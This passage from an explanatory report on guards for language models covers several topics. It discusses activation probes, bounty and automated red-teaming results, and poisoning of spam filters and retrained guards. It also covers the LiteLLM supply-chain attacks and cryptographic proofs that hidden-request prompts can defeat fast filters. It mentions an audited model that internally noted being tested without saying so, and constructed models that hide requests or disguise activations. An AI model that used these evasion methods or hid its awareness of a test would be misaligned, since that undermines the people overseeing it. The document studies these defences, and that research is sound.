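The absolute result is more impressive than the comparison. People with a financial incentive and a practical target spent over 1,700 hours attacking a guard that refuses one exchange in 2,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. Kanwat's retrained guard held up far worse, but the search used against it received the guard's exact scores, while these attackers had to work from refusals.

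### A guard that depends on the model it guards

To measure how much their guards agree, Cunningham and colleagues also ranked the attackers' exchanges by each guard's score and correlated the rankings. The probe's ranking correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. They conclude that the probe and the classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do. The combined scores support this, since adding the probe to the Haiku classifier reduced successful attacks much more than adding a second external classifier did.

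The result is slightly surprising because the probe was trained on the same kind of data, which another Constitutional Classifier had labeled. The difference must come largely from differences in the guards' inputs. But the correlation is between the guards' rankings, not their failures, so it can't be used in the joint-failure formula. In the final system, the external classifier also doesn't check the 94.5% of traffic that the probe does not forward, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough avoids the second guard.

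Whether an attacker can do that depends on the guarded model, because the probe has no other source of information. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible because the model has to decode a disguised question to answer it usefully, and traces of the meaning should appear in its activations. A smaller external classifier may fail to decode the question at all.

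However, the bounty programme tested the probe only as part of the whole system, and nobody has published an adaptive attack on the probe alone. The simpler probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment failed against an adaptive attacker. Anthropic's probe might well fare differently, because Anthropic trained it on far more varied attacks and put an external classifier behind it.

The weights in W fit the activations of one model, so each new model needs a new probe. Only a company that runs the model itself can use a probe. Cloudflare's firewall cannot, and a business that buys access to Claude has to rely on Anthropic to use one.

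A linear probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more general way to read activations. One language model turns a set of activations into a description that a person can read, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. The two are trained together to bring the reconstruction close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

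This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, although they became more informative as training went on. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants such tools anyway because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. By December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

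### Beyond the original subject

All the results so far concern CBRN weapons. When Anthropic first deployed the classifiers with a new model in May 2025, it described their target as "a narrow class of harmful information". That narrowness makes the job easier because, unlike with prompt injection, experts can list what belongs to the class and few ordinary users ask about it.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how many harmless questions a wider boundary can block. Its classifiers also cover cybersecurity, and at launch they blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and did not want to delay the release by weeks or months to refine the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false positives and accepted them.

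Anthropic replaced refusals with a "fallback". When a classifier flags a biology question, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so a student who asks about cell division still gets an answer. Because a false alarm does less harm this way, Anthropic can set a stricter threshold than a service that has to choose between answering and blocking.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It says it verified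 that the new classifier generally still triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure for the effect on the miss rate.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers caught most of the requests in Anthropic's own tests. According to Fable 5's system card, the model scored about as well on those tests as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model it fell back to. The test questions were not disguised, though, so the scores measure the classifiers' coverage more than their resistance to attack.

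Soon after the launch, an outsider said he had jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle while people use "jailbreak" for anything from one improper sentence to a method that works on every question. Anthropic later worked with partner organisations to develop a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and published a draft.

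### Government testers and automated attackers

Anthropic has also given its classifiers to government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Unlike the bounty hunters, these testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. An attacker who sees a score can tell whether a change in wording helped, even if the guard still blocks the request. Anthropic reports that seeing the scores helped testers find vulnerabilities faster, and that those who worked with a system for a long time found more complex ones. It has not published rates that can be compared with those from the bounty programme.

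In the most important later test, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with human attackers. Between April and September 2026, the company ran bounties on eight questions against three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. It then ran the automated system on the same questions. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

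This considerably weakens the case from human red-teaming. If software can find attacks in two days that people did not find in months, 1,736 hours of human effort is a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. Anthropic has not yet said how much harmful detail the successful attacks obtained, so the classifiers may have leaked only slightly more than before. Its attacker may also have had better access than an outsider would. But outsiders have capable models too, and the experts who broke the cascade were already using automated tools.

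Defenders also benefit, because Anthropic can now test a new classifier thoroughly in two days and retrain it on what the software finds. In the same document, Anthropic writes that it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because they keep adapting.

### When the guard was switched off

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors use to rate and test the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

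The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewing the classifiers' records could have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. This suggests little or no serious misuse, though the search relied on another language model, and Constantin gives no miss rate for it.

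Cunningham and colleagues had warned in January 2026, while the flag was still set, that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can act as jailbreaks. Their bounty programme measured how often attackers got past a running classifier. A customer also needs to know what share of traffic reaches the classifier, who is exempt from it, and whether anyone would notice if it stopped working.

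## Corrupting the guard itself: training data, model files and gateway software

The attackers in Anthropic's bounty programme could not change the classifiers they had to get past. Other attackers can corrupt the classifier itself by poisoning its training data, replacing the file that holds its weights, or taking over the software that runs it. Poisoning was already a problem for spam filters.

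### Poisoned mail

The owner of a spam filter retrains it, perhaps every week, on newly arrived mail so that it keeps up with new kinds of spam. Spammers wrote much of that mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested how much damage spammers could do through the training mail to SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads.

SpamBayes scores each word. Before some smoothing, the score is

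score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter combines the scores of the most telling words in a message and labels it spam, legitimate or unsure.

In the main attack, the spammer fills messages with ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam, which raises the words' scores. Suppose the owner has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and "invoice" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and two of the spam. Its score is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.004), or about 0.09. If the owner then adds 101 attack messages that contain the word, the fraction of spam containing it rises to 103 / 5,101, or about 0.02, and its score rises to 0.83.

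The filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages when attack messages made up about 1% of the training mail. According to Nelson and colleagues, most users would gain nothing by keeping a filter that inaccurate. But the attack messages were so long that a simple length limit might have stopped them. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

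A second attack targeted a single expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. A spammer who could guess 30% of the words in that message changed its classification in 60% of cases.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called "reject on negative impact". The owner trains a small filter with and without the new message, tests both versions on 50 other messages, and repeats this five times with different samples. If the new message makes the filter noticeably worse, the owner leaves it out of the training data. Each message from the main attack reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cutoff between those values separated the two groups perfectly. The defence rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages, though a sample that small is compatible with a false rejection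 rate of up to 2.5%.

The defence failed against the targeted attack. The attack messages damaged the classification of one future email, which was not among the 50 test messages, so they looked no worse than ordinary spam.

### Rapid Response

Guards for language models also have to keep up with new attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue that because no defence has yet stopped every jailbreak, developers should concentrate on noticing new ones and blocking them quickly.

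The process starts when the developer discovers that a jailbreak has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that this happens only after users have received the answers, for instance when a slower model or a person reviews them. The developer gives the successful prompt to a language model, which summarises its strategy and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. In the experiments, the model made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The developer then mixes the new prompts with harmless ones from WildChat, fine-tunes the guard on the mixture, and resets the threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

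Peng and colleagues tried this with Llama Guard 2 in front of three different models, using six kinds of jailbreak. After the guard had trained on one observed example of each kind and its variants, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for modified versions. When the team trained the guard only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Regular expressions written by a language model also worked well on the original kinds of attack, but much worse on the modified ones.

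A developer would probably see smaller gains in practice. Peng and colleagues chose the modified attacks in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the retrained guard. The guard refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before, but they acknowledge that this is partly because both the training and the test used WildChat.

Rapid Response also lets the first attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues consider this more acceptable when an attacker needs many answers over a long period than when one answer can cause serious harm. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic is mainly concerned with attackers who need many answers, and that it uses Rapid Response in its deployed safeguards.

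### Learning from hostile traffic

A guard retrained this way learns from text that attackers wrote. One observed prompt can serve as the pattern for hundreds of training examples, which gives whoever wrote it considerable indirect influence over the next version of the guard. Huang and colleagues found that attackers who corrupt about 1% of the training data can make the retrained guard flag chosen kinds of harmless prompts or let jailbreaks through.

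A developer could refuse to train on outside traffic, but then the guard would learn about new attacks only if the developer's own staff or software produced them first. Most developers will probably have to accept some hostile training data and try to limit its effects.

Ordinary accuracy tests are good at detecting poisoning that lowers a guard's overall accuracy, but they can miss poisoning aimed at particular inputs, which NIST's catalogue treats separately. Suppose a poisoned guard flags every question about one subject, and that subject makes up 0.1% of harmless traffic. A random test set of 2,000 harmless prompts will contain about two such questions and has a 14% chance of containing none. If the guard normally flags ten of the 2,000, nobody will be alarmed when it flags 12.

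The developer can find more of these problems by testing each subject, format and customer group separately, on prompts kept out of training. But these test sets are expensive to build and cover only the subjects someone thought to include.

In a staged rollout, the developer also tests the new guard on real traffic, starting with, say, 1% of requests. At a service with 1,000,000 harmless prompts a day, that share would include about ten questions on the affected subject, and some of the blocked users might complain. Meanwhile, the old guard still handles the other 99%, and the new attack can get past it. Ordinary users are also unlikely to reveal a weakness that only the attacker knows how to trigger.

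Human reviewers could read the training data, but Peng and colleagues' setup would give them up to 6,000 texts, from six strategies with 1,000 attempts each. At 20 seconds per text, one reviewer would need about 33 hours. Reading only the observed prompts is much faster. But a reviewer who judges one text at a time may find nothing wrong, because the harm can come from the combined effect of many examples. In the spam study, for example, every attack message was correctly labeled spam.

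If poisoning gets through anyway, the developer can roll back to an earlier version of the guard, much as Cloudflare ended its November 2025 outage by restoring an earlier file. This removes the damage, but also the protection against every attack the guard has learned to detect since that version. A developer who discovers the poisoning late must also work out which version was the last clean one.

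Recovering from poisoned training data is easier if the developer has recorded where each example came from, including which account sent each original prompt and which prompt each generated variant was based on. The developer can then delete a malicious prompt and all its variants, and retrain. The developer can also use these records to limit how many examples one account contributes, though an attacker can open many accounts. Keeping the records means storing users' prompts, which creates a privacy risk.

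*Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* (Bolloju, 2026) describes a retraining loop used in practice. Bolloju's team started with almost no real attacks, so it generated harmful prompts, sorted them by goal and by how the prompt disguised that goal, and used an automated judge to check the labels. Software agents now continually attack the live guard. The next training set includes attacks verified to have got through, along with legitimate prompts that the guard wrongly blocked. The team releases a retrained guard only if it still catches as many harmful prompts as before and its false positives stay within a set limit.

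Strangers have less influence over this loop than over Rapid Response, because the team's own agents supply most of the attacks. But this also means the guard learns mainly the attacks that those agents can invent. The agents produce so many findings that sorting out the false positives is itself a problem. A guard could also meet both conditions of the release check while failing on one narrow subject, which is a common weakness of accuracy tests.

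### What a gateway holds

An attacker who controls the software around a guard doesn't need to poison the guard's training data. Many companies run their guards in an AI gateway, a program that all their applications use to call language models. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that Python programmers install 15 to 20 million times a week. It gives applications a single interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, manages budgets and keeps logs.

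The gateway needs the company's key for each model provider, and it handles the prompts and answers of every application. An attacker who breaks into one chatbot's server gets that chatbot's data and keys, but one who controls the gateway could read the traffic of all the applications, run up bills on the company's accounts, and make every guard return "safe".

Even an ordinary bug in how the gateway handles guards can expose these secrets. In March 2026, LiteLLM, the company that maintains the gateway, reported that some guards written by customers returned the whole request along with their verdict. The guards needed only the prompt, but the gateway logged everything they returned, including API keys in plain text. The keys were visible to administrators in the spending logs and to anyone with access to the monitoring system.

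### The compromise of March 2026

Six days after that incident, on 24 March, attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 had the same change and an extra file that Python processes whenever it starts. The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens, encrypted them, and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own.

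The attackers got in through a security tool that, like a second classifier placed in front of the first, needed protection of its own. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities, without specifying which version to install. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment containing long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so the infected scanner could read them. The attackers then uploaded their packages straight to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code.

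LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at two hours and 32 minutes, including an hour and 19 minutes before the first user report. PyPI's figure is probably right, since PyPI runs the registry and breaks down the time. FutureSearch, whose systems use the package, says it made that first report (*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026).

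Programmers and automated systems downloaded the infected versions more than 119,000 times, about 780 times a minute. The normal rate is about 1,700 a minute, so PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

The number of organisations that lost secrets is harder to estimate, because an automated build system may install the same package many times. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The pipeline figure is over three times the number of downloads, so it may include many pipelines that could have installed the package but did not. CloudSEK describes its figures as reconstructed estimates of exposure that need independent verification.

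### A second compromise, with a valid signature

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process within days. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia lists isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, and short-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. The company also began signing its Docker images, which package the gateway with everything it needs to run. Despite these changes, attackers got malware into an official release in October.

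*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for coding agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked this one. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token for GitHub, the service that hosts LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository. The attacker used it to collect two engineers' tokens.

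The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. It did not get the required approvals, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker did both with stolen tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

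The infected version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20, after waking the people who had access to them. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also attributes the release to stolen GitHub tokens. This malware was more closely tailored to its target. It took the model providers' keys from the gateway's own database and installed a backdoor (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*).

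The known purpose of both attacks was to steal credentials. No account of either describes tampering with a guard's verdicts, but code running inside the gateway could have altered them too.

### Signed files, pinned versions and least privilege

To sign a file, a publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Customers recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. This works for a guard's weights as it does for a program. The signature should also cover the guard's settings, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 could disable a guard without changing its weights.

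A valid signature shows that the key holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not what happened before the signing. In October, LiteLLM's own system "built, signed and published" the malware, so checking the signature would not have helped. A guard trained on poisoned data can also have a valid signature.

Customers can also pin their dependencies, which means fixing the exact version of each package they install. PyPI recommends using a lock file that records each package's version number and hash, and setting a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any package published in the last few days. The table shows how much each precaution would have helped against the two attacks.

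| Customer's precaution | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version and its hash | Protected | Protected |
| Waiting three days before installing | Protected | Protected |
| Checking the publisher's signature | Could have exposed the false release, if LiteLLM had already been signing | No help |
| Using LiteLLM's official Docker image | Protected, because the image pinned its dependencies | Infected, if the customer installed the newest image |

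However, a pinned version keeps its old flaws. In March, LiteLLM advised customers to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. LiteLLM later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had an SQL injection vulnerability in the code that checks API keys. A customer who pinned 1.82.6 and never upgraded would have avoided the malware but kept that vulnerability.

PyPI therefore advises customers to combine a cooldown with a scanner that lets urgent security fixes through at once. The Trivy case shows that the scanner needs pinning too. Customers may also have less time than before to install fixes, because AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to attack systems that lack it. For the most severe flaws, LiteLLM now gives customers the fix privately before publishing anything.

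The principle of least privilege gives each part of a system only the access it needs, which limits what an attacker gains from a compromise. The vulnerability scanner needed to read LiteLLM's code but did not need the publishing credentials. The platform for coding agents needed permission to propose changes to some repositories, but it held a token with owner-level access. Short-lived credentials also limit an attacker's gains, because a key that expired within hours in May would have been useless in October.

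A guard only has to read text and return a score, so a company can run it as a separate process without the providers' keys, the request headers or an open internet connection. An attacker who corrupted the guard's software could then change its verdicts but would find few secrets to steal. Running the guard separately adds some delay to each request and another component that can fail.

The gateway's own access is harder to reduce, because the gateway has to use the keys and pass on the prompts. A company can still give each application its own provider key with a spending limit, and delete logged prompts when it no longer needs them.

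## What theorems say about perfect filters and about checking a filter

Tests and bug bounties show how a guard did against the attacks people tried, but a proof can cover every possible attack. Two groups of researchers have used proofs to study how good a guard can be in principle. One group, which includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, studied guards that run much faster than the model they protect. The other put no limit on the guard's speed and asked when a guard can avoid errors altogether, and whether a program can check a guard for errors. Most of their results are negative, but these results depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

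### Time-lock puzzles

Goldwasser's group relies on the time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The sender can lock a message quickly, but anyone who wants to read it must first do a computation whose length the sender chose. Using more computers doesn't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

To make a puzzle, the sender multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

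s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, keep the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. The sender can take a shortcut. If e is the remainder of 2^t after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), then r^e gives the same answer.

Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. The ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle n has hundreds of digits, so outsiders can't easily find p and q, and t is large enough to keep a solver busy for as long as the sender wants.

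Nobody has proved that outsiders lack a shortcut, but cryptographers have not found one in decades of work. A large quantum computer would break this version, but newer puzzles use a different problem that may resist quantum attacks.

### Hiding a request from a faster filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, applied these puzzles to prompt filters, which read only the prompt. In their setting, the operator does not trust the language model. The filter's developer can query the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. The filter must also pass most harmless prompts, so it cannot simply block everything.

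The proof hides a harmful request in the randomness of a harmless prompt. A program that generates text picks each word partly by chance. If it gives "big" and "large" equal probability, one random bit decides between them, and somebody with the same program can work out the bit from the word. Over a long text, the bits can carry a message. Ball and colleagues designed a way to generate text so that the bits can be recovered even when the probabilities are unequal, while the text stays almost exactly as varied as before.

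The attacker replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Until someone solves the puzzle, these look like random bits. The model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the attacker's prompts from harmless ones, so it blocks both about equally often.

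The exact statement uses a time limit t per token and a security parameter λ (lambda), which sets the size of the numbers in the puzzle. The theorem holds for some constant ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1. For any language model M that runs in about t steps per token, and any fast generator of harmless prompts with enough randomness, there exist a modified model M′, somewhat slower than M, and a generator of attack prompts. M′ answers the attack prompts almost exactly as M would answer the hidden requests, and answers nearly all harmless prompts exactly as M does. If the puzzles are secure, no filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε can distinguish the two kinds of prompt with more than a small advantage over guessing, and that advantage shrinks as λ grows. The proof also assumes that harmful requests make up a small share of possible messages, so that a harmless prompt rarely decodes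 to one by chance.

The speed gap matters because the model must be able to solve a puzzle that the filter cannot. The theorem requires a large gap. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million. It would not apply to a filter that used a hundredth of the model's time, or ten billion steps. Ball and colleagues do not give a value for ε, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate how large a particular filter has to be.

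A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless concludes that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. It notes that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models that such guards protect. The recommendation may be sensible, but it goes beyond the theorem, which does not show that filters fail when the gap in resources is smaller, or that equal resources are enough.

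Two further theorems also apply to slower filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model's maker has published a public key, the attacker can encrypt the request so that no filter can recognise it in a practical amount of time. These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

### Harmful outputs that look harmless

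In the prompt theorem, the model's answer is ordinary text, so a guard that checks answers could still catch any weapon instructions in it. This theorem alone therefore does not show that an attacker can defeat a firewall that checks both prompts and answers.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which read the prompt and the answer. They acknowledge that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics.

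A harm function gives every output a score, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. For every language model M whose outputs have enough randomness, and every such harm function, the proof constructs another model M′ and another harm function. Under the new function, the outputs of M′ are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from ordinary outputs of M. The new function also agrees with the old one on almost all of M's ordinary outputs. The result again assumes secure time-lock puzzles.

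This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. M′ can create a puzzle quickly however long it takes to solve, so it can hide its message in one that is far too hard for the filter. The formal version uses a puzzle that takes 2^λ steps to solve and covers filters that run for up to 2^(ελ) steps, while the model's running time grows much more slowly with λ. The harm function solves the puzzle and rates the hidden message. It can take as long as necessary, because it represents the eventual effect on the world and nobody has to run it.

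The result is weakened by the harm function, which Ball and colleagues designed for the proof. It can rate a text as harmful because of a hidden message that no reader will ever have time to decode. They note that an easier puzzle would also work, but the result would then cover only filters with less time. This version is closer to a real threat, since a recipient might spend a week decoding an answer that the filter had a second to check. An earlier impossibility result for output filters, by Glukhov and colleagues, used a secret shared between the model and the recipient, which the puzzle makes unnecessary.

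### A filter as powerful as the model

An operator could avoid the prompt theorem by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that this raises the question of "how to align the filter itself". *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture Greg Gluch gave at MIT, adds that a trusted filter with the model's abilities could replace the untrusted model. If the operator doesn't trust the filter either, they still have the original problem, now with the filter. The theorem does not rule out an equally powerful filter, but an attacker might still find inputs that fool it.

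This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee from a second model, but a weaker one against using a second model at all. A guard only has to return a verdict, and training a powerful model to do that reliably may be easier than training it to answer every request safely. The guard can also reduce harm without being fully aligned, as long as it rarely fails on the same inputs as the model it guards.

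Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. In their proof, M′ has to decode the hidden request before it can answer, so a guard that reads activations, as Anthropic's probe does, might detect the request without solving the puzzle. The prompt theorem neither rules this out nor shows that it would work, and someone who built a malicious model could also try to disguise its activations.

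### Contrived models and real ones

Ball and colleagues admit that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it searches its prompts for time-lock puzzles. Marinov and Fitzgerald write in their notes that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. It shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, so Quanta Magazine goes too far when it concludes, in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

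*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) states a likely objection to related cryptographic results: "SGD is not a cryptographer." Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for training neural networks, is unlikely to invent cryptographic machinery by accident, but a person could deliberately build a model that contains it. The objection is therefore much more reassuring to a company that trained its own model than to one that downloaded a stranger's weights or to a regulator that can only query the model.

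Ball and colleagues also point to cases where flaws that looked artificial later caused real damage. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, through a weakness that experts had considered theoretical. In 2025, Fairoze and colleagues got past the safeguards of several commercial chat models with a simpler method inspired by the prompt theorem. Their success shows that a gap in ability between filter and model can matter in practice, but it does not confirm the theorem, because their method used no real cryptography.

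### When an exact guard exists

The theorems so far concern what a guard can do in limited time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) sets no time limit. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. An exact guard is both, so it has no misses and no false positives. A guard can easily be sound alone by blocking everything, or permissive alone by passing everything.

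A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly determine whether the policy forbids it. The main theorem covers models that can produce every finite string of characters. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a text is forbidden. They run the model on each combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until it produces that text. The search always ends because the model can produce any text. They then give the text and the prompt that produced it to the guard, whose verdict must be right. The search and the guard together therefore decide the policy.

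If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get an exact guard, which the theorem rules out. A sound guard must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

The table shows how much depends on the policy.

| What the policy forbids | Exact guard possible? | Reason |
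|---|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can search the text |
| Every false sentence of arithmetic, and no true one | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| Programs that will ever perform a harmful action | No | The halting problem |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within 1,000 steps | Yes | Running the program for 1,000 steps in isolation gives the answer |

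The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. If we add a harmful action to the end of any harmless program, the new program performs that action exactly when the original stops. An exact guard for the third policy in the table could therefore solve the halting problem.

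The definition also covers a guard that is itself a language model, because such a guard takes text, runs a computation and returns a verdict. More parameters or better training data may reduce its errors, but they cannot make an undecidable policy decidable. The limit also applies to a language model that picks its words at random. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, every randomised guard has some output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

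Removing the guard and training the model to write only permitted text does not help either. For the two undecidable policies in the table, there would be infinitely many permitted texts that such a model could not produce.

### Checking a guard

Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can read a guard's code and correctly report, for every guard, whether it is sound, if infinitely many outputs are forbidden and the model can produce any string. Under these conditions, a company can't end the regress with a program that correctly checks every guard.

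The proof turns an arbitrary program P into a guard. When the guard receives an output of k characters, it runs P for k steps. If P has stopped by then, the guard passes the output. Otherwise, the guard blocks it. The guard always finishes because it runs P for at most k steps.

If P never stops, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If P stops after 5,000 steps, the guard passes every output of 5,000 characters or more. Infinitely many texts are forbidden and only finitely many are shorter than 5,000 characters, so the guard passes at least one forbidden text and is unsound. A checker that correctly determined whether this guard is sound would also determine whether P stops, and no algorithm can do that for every P.

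This theorem has much weaker assumptions than the main one, because it holds even when the policy is decidable. For example, the rule that no output may contain the word "password" forbids infinitely many texts, and a one-line program enforces it exactly. Yet no algorithm can correctly check every program proposed as a guard for this rule. The difficulty comes from the guard's code, which can be arbitrarily complicated even when the rule is simple.

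A second language model that reviews the first guard's code is also an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it and to any further reviewer. A chain of reviewers therefore cannot end in an automatic checker that is right about every guard, though it can end in a particular guard that somebody has proved sound, such as the one-line search for "password". A checker that answers "don't know" when it cannot decide whether a guard is sound could also be useful.

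Researchers have begun to check individual neural guards in this way. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a method that uses proofs instead of attack success rates. The method draws boxes around harmful examples in the space of a classifier's internal representations and tests whether the classifier would accept any point inside them. The team applied the method to three toxicity classifiers it had trained, the largest with eight billion parameters, and found such points for all three. These points are not necessarily working attacks, because a point in that space need not correspond to a sentence anyone could type. The results do show that researchers can analyse a particular guard mathematically, even though no method works for every guard.

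### Bounded outputs and average errors

Deployed models stop at some maximum length, so they cannot produce every string. The main theorem therefore does not apply to them, and it cannot show that a particular deployed guard must make errors. With a length limit, only finitely many outputs are possible, so a guard could be exact by checking each output against a complete list of the forbidden ones. Such a list is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 sequences of just 100 tokens. If the policy is undecidable without a length limit, there is also no algorithm that produces the correct list for every length limit.

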